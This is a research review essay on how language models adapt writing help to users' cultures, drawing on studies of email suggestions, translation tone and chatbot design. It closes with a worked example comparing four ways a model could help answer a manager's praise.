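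This doesn't prove that the emails became more American. Two groups that share an assistant will write more alike whatever conversational norms its suggestions follow, and the texts also became more alike within each country. The researchers looked for the direction of the change by comparing texts from one country written with suggestions to texts from the other written without them. Indian writers moved towards unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved towards unaided Indians by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the difference between them could come from the Indian writers' heavier use of suggestions.

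Agarwal and colleagues warn that such suggestions could make an email too direct and informal for a superior who expects deference. But they didn't measure directness or formality. One of the most common phrases GPT-4o suggested for the email was "finds you well", which is formal if anything. The loss of detail is easier to see in the texts about festivals. One Indian writer who had no suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family at Diwali, while another who had them wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

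The researchers also conclude that the Americans benefited more, but this depends on how benefit is measured. Suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but each accepted suggestion saved the Americans more effort. Indian writers edited suggestions in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%. The researchers call this difference significant, but their test treats 100 resamples of the same data as separate observations. With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

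### How people receive a model's tone

For *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, GPT-4.5 translated five emails from American employees to their supervisors into Japanese, using three different prompts. Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from a supervisor's point of view, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only for a translation | 5.52 | 5.41 |
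| Names a Japanese recipient | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The plain translations addressed the supervisor by first name with a polite suffix. GPT-4.5 switched to surnames when the prompt named a Japanese recipient, but that prompt also told it to act as a bilingual business translator, which may have helped.

The readers gave even the first-name versions about 5.5 out of 7, so the mistake did little harm on average. The harm could be greater for a real manager whose own authority is at stake. On the other hand, each reader saw three versions of every email, which probably made the differences more noticeable than in an ordinary inbox. The improvement is still worth having, because the user only has to add a line about the recipient and the model doesn't have to guess anything about the user.

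A model's tone also matters when it speaks as itself. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday topics such as food. Some versions had a more human design, with slang, emojis, a personal name and uneven response times. Some were more sociable, with more warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. The researchers tested every combination of these two features.

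Across all six countries, people wrote more to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, but they didn't trust it more. In a game where they could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave both versions practically the same amount. Results varied by country. Brazilians responded well to the humanlike versions. Japanese participants were less inclined to reuse the version that combined the human design with a factual manner, trusted it less and were less likely to see it as a friend.

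These national results are weak evidence about tone. The slang, emojis and delays were combined, so nobody can tell which of them the Japanese participants disliked. Each version had only about 100 people per country. The researchers also made 108 comparisons (six countries, three versions and six outcomes), of which about five would look significant by chance. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

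Evidence from 2026 is less direct. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using models for emotional support. The share who did so ranged from 20% to 59%, and people in the English-speaking countries had more positive views than those in continental Europe. One reason could be that the models' manner suits English speakers, but the survey measured trust, use and perceived benefits, not reactions to tone. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), which examined how a chatbot's style affects people's decisions, describes many of its own cues as "English-centric" and calls for research across cultures. Little is known about how users in different countries feel about a model's modesty or directness.

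### One question before the draft

Suppose a user wants help telling a professor that a report will be late. The best wording may depend on whether the professor already knows about the problem, which the model can't work out from the professor's nationality. *PragAlign* describes a system for such cases. Its Context Reader labels each relevant detail as observed, inferred or unknown, and its Gap Policy then decides whether an unknown detail could change the reply. If so, the system asks the user one question. Otherwise, it drafts the reply immediately. Both parts are fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, and a separate, unchanged model writes the reply.

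Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers judged replies to ten situations, each in their own language. They ranked PragAlign's reply against two others from the same writing model. One came from a plain request ("Direct"), and the other from a request with a general reminder about relationship, channel and tone ("Rule"). In the table, a lower average rank is better:

| | Average rank, Chinese | Ranked last, Chinese | Average rank, Japanese | Ranked last, Japanese |
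|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 46.7% | 1.87 | 16.7% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 41.1% | 2.17 | 46.7% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 12.2% | 1.97 | 36.7% |

The Chinese judges clearly preferred PragAlign. The paper's main test overstates the evidence because it treats all 90 rankings as independent, even though each judge made ten. But the result also holds if we count judges instead of rankings, since PragAlign had the best average rank for eight of the nine. If the judges had no real preference, a result this strong would occur only about once in a thousand times.

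Three judges are too few to establish what Japanese speakers prefer. None of them gave PragAlign the best average rank, but that would happen about 30% of the time if they chose at random. The result is compatible with anywhere from none to about 70% of Japanese speakers preferring PragAlign. There is still some sign of a real difference between the groups. If language made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that the four people who didn't favour PragAlign included all three Japanese judges. Because each group read different texts, the difference could come from the Japanese wording of the replies rather than from Japanese expectations.

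The judges saw only the finished replies and never had to answer PragAlign's questions themselves, so the study can't show whether users would find the questions a nuisance. Whenever PragAlign did ask, its draft could use a fact that the other two lacked. This is the purpose of asking, but it means that some of the advantage may come from better information rather than better tact.

In *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), Saha, Pandey and Choudhury argue more broadly that a model should recognise that customs vary, and should ask or explain its uncertainty when it doesn't know enough. In *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, their university in Abu Dhabi, Saha points out that people can be culturally competent without knowing every culture.

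This approach depends on the model noticing when culture matters. The same article describes a test in which GPT-4o read book reviews and marked culture-specific passages that would puzzle readers from India, Mexico or the United States. It found 65% of these passages, but it was right about only 49% of the passages it marked. If a model did no better with etiquette, about half of its questions would be unnecessary, and it would miss about a third of the cases where it should have asked.

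### The case for adapting

A model that treats all users alike still follows a particular culture's norms, as when it suggests Christmas to a writer in Delhi or accepts an Iranian boss's offer of coffee at once. Users who share those norms get help that fits, while others have to correct it or send a message that may sound rude. Agarwal and colleagues add that text written with such suggestions may become training data for later models, which would reinforce the same norms.

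One reply is that users can tell the model what they need, and the model should adapt only to that. In the Japanese email study, one extra line in the prompt produced most of the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found, in a preliminary check, that GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the preceding text had an Indian context.

Supporters of adaptation can reasonably answer that users can only correct mistakes they notice. An American who has never written to a Japanese supervisor may not realise that using the supervisor's first name is a problem. Many tools, including autocomplete, also have nowhere to type an instruction.

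### The case against guessing

A model that adapts without instructions has to guess the user's culture, usually from a name or a language. Models can often infer a user's country from such cues, but the country doesn't determine the user's manners. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* lists risks of personalising by culture, including stereotyping, overcorrecting what the user meant and overlooking people with two cultures.

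A woman with an Iranian surname may have grown up in Los Angeles and may use taarof with her grandmother but never at work. Or she may have left Iran partly to get away from rules about rank, in which case a model that makes her emails more deferential would impose a custom she has rejected. Guesses about one trait can also bring in assumptions about another, as when GPT-4o insisted on paying the bill and gave a man's duty to pay as its reason.

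Even a correct guess about a user's country is weak evidence about that person. In an earlier experiment with 1,100 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that participants in six countries, including Brazil and India, saw the same chatbot as more humanlike on average than participants in four others, including Germany and Japan, did (3.98 versus 3.29 out of 5). But people varied so widely that, if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second only about two times in three.

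How a model adapts may also depend on which cue reveals the user's background. As their titles indicate, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) both found that the results of personalisation vary with the cue. A model could therefore treat two people with the same background differently because one gave a name and the other mentioned a home town. A fixed default is at least predictable, so users can learn to correct for it, whereas someone who gets a humbler draft than a colleague because of a cue may never find out.

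Supporters can reply that refusing to guess also harms some users, and that most of these objections concern bad guesses. A model could treat a name as weak evidence and a stated workplace as strong evidence, and it could tell the user what it has assumed. This answers much of the objection, but not the part about customs a user has left behind, because even an accurate guess about where someone comes from doesn't show whether they still want to follow its customs.

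Hardly anyone objects to a model using Japanese etiquette when the user has said that the recipient is Japanese. The remaining disagreement is about what the model should do when nobody has mentioned a culture. The case against guessing seems stronger the less effort it takes to ask. Since a draft usually has to suit its reader, the user's own background is often the wrong thing to guess.

### What OpenAI's guidelines allow

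OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives each instruction a level of authority. The lowest level is the guideline, a default that context can override without an explicit request. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Context can include background knowledge and the user's history. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to let localisation override anything above guideline level in its own consumer products, except to comply with the law.

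In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it wants its systems to reflect local "cultural norms and values", and that it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. It allows localisation to change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

Under this rule, users in London and Tehran who ask how Iranians respond to a boss's offer of coffee should get the same information, perhaps in a different tone. The rule is harder to apply when a user asks the model to draft a reply to praise. A draft that accepts the praise differs from one that declines it in content as well as tone, but neither changes what the model presents as fact, so both seem to be allowed. Allowing the model to use contextual cues also leaves open how strong a cue should be before the model acts on it.

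OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which could affect how a model responds to a user who describes a custom wrongly. It doesn't mention localisation. Models don't always meet the targets these documents set. In OpenAI's own tests of the whole range of intended behaviour, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

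### One compliment, four ways to help

Suppose a user writes in English that her manager has just emailed to praise her report, and asks what to say. She signs her message "Mei Lin" and gives no other details. The model could respond in at least four ways:

| Approach | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Follow the default | "Thank you! I'm really glad you liked it." |
| Infer the culture | "You praise me too much. I still have a lot to learn." |
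| Ask | "Will anyone besides your manager see your reply?" |
| Offer two versions with reasons | "Thank you, I'm glad it was useful" for a private reply, or "Thank you, the team helped me a great deal" if colleagues will see it or your manager values modesty |

The default works quite well here. Plain thanks is normal in a British or American office, and students in Mainland China rated it the most appropriate reply in Spencer-Oatey and Ng's survey. It could still seem a little self-satisfied to an older manager or colleagues who had helped with the report.

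Inferring the culture is the riskiest choice. It requires assuming that Mei follows Chinese norms, that those norms still favour turning down praise, and that her manager shares them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be right only about half the time. The second is doubtful, since the same students disliked outright denial. If Mei grew up in Manchester and her manager is from Leeds, the draft will sound strange, and she may well realise that her name was the reason.

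A question is useful when the user knows the answer and the answer would change the draft. Mei knows who will read her email, but she may not know how people in a new office usually respond to praise. That could be why she asked for help, so asking her about local custom might not be useful.

Giving two versions, with reasons for each, avoids both problems. Mei can use what she knows about her manager without having to explain it, and she can see what each version assumes. The labels should describe situations, because "the Chinese version" would bring the stereotype back. The answer is slightly longer, which is trivial in a chat but impractical in autocomplete or live translation. Those tools could let users choose in advance. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* proposes a menu with profiles such as "Japanese workplace", and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that users upload samples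 of their own writing, which would fit the tool to a person instead of a country.

Praise is an easy case because one reply can combine thanks with modesty. But if Mei asked how to answer her boss's offer of coffee and didn't say where she worked, the replies for the two cultures would be "yes" and "no". She might not know which to choose, so the model should ask where her office is.

Offering two versions looks like the best of the four kinds of help for a written reply to praise, but this is a judgement, not an experimental result. *PragAlign* compared a system that can ask questions with two that can't, and did not test cultural guessing or paired drafts. A better trial would give all four kinds of help to people with real messages to answer, then record which drafts they sent and how the recipients reacted.
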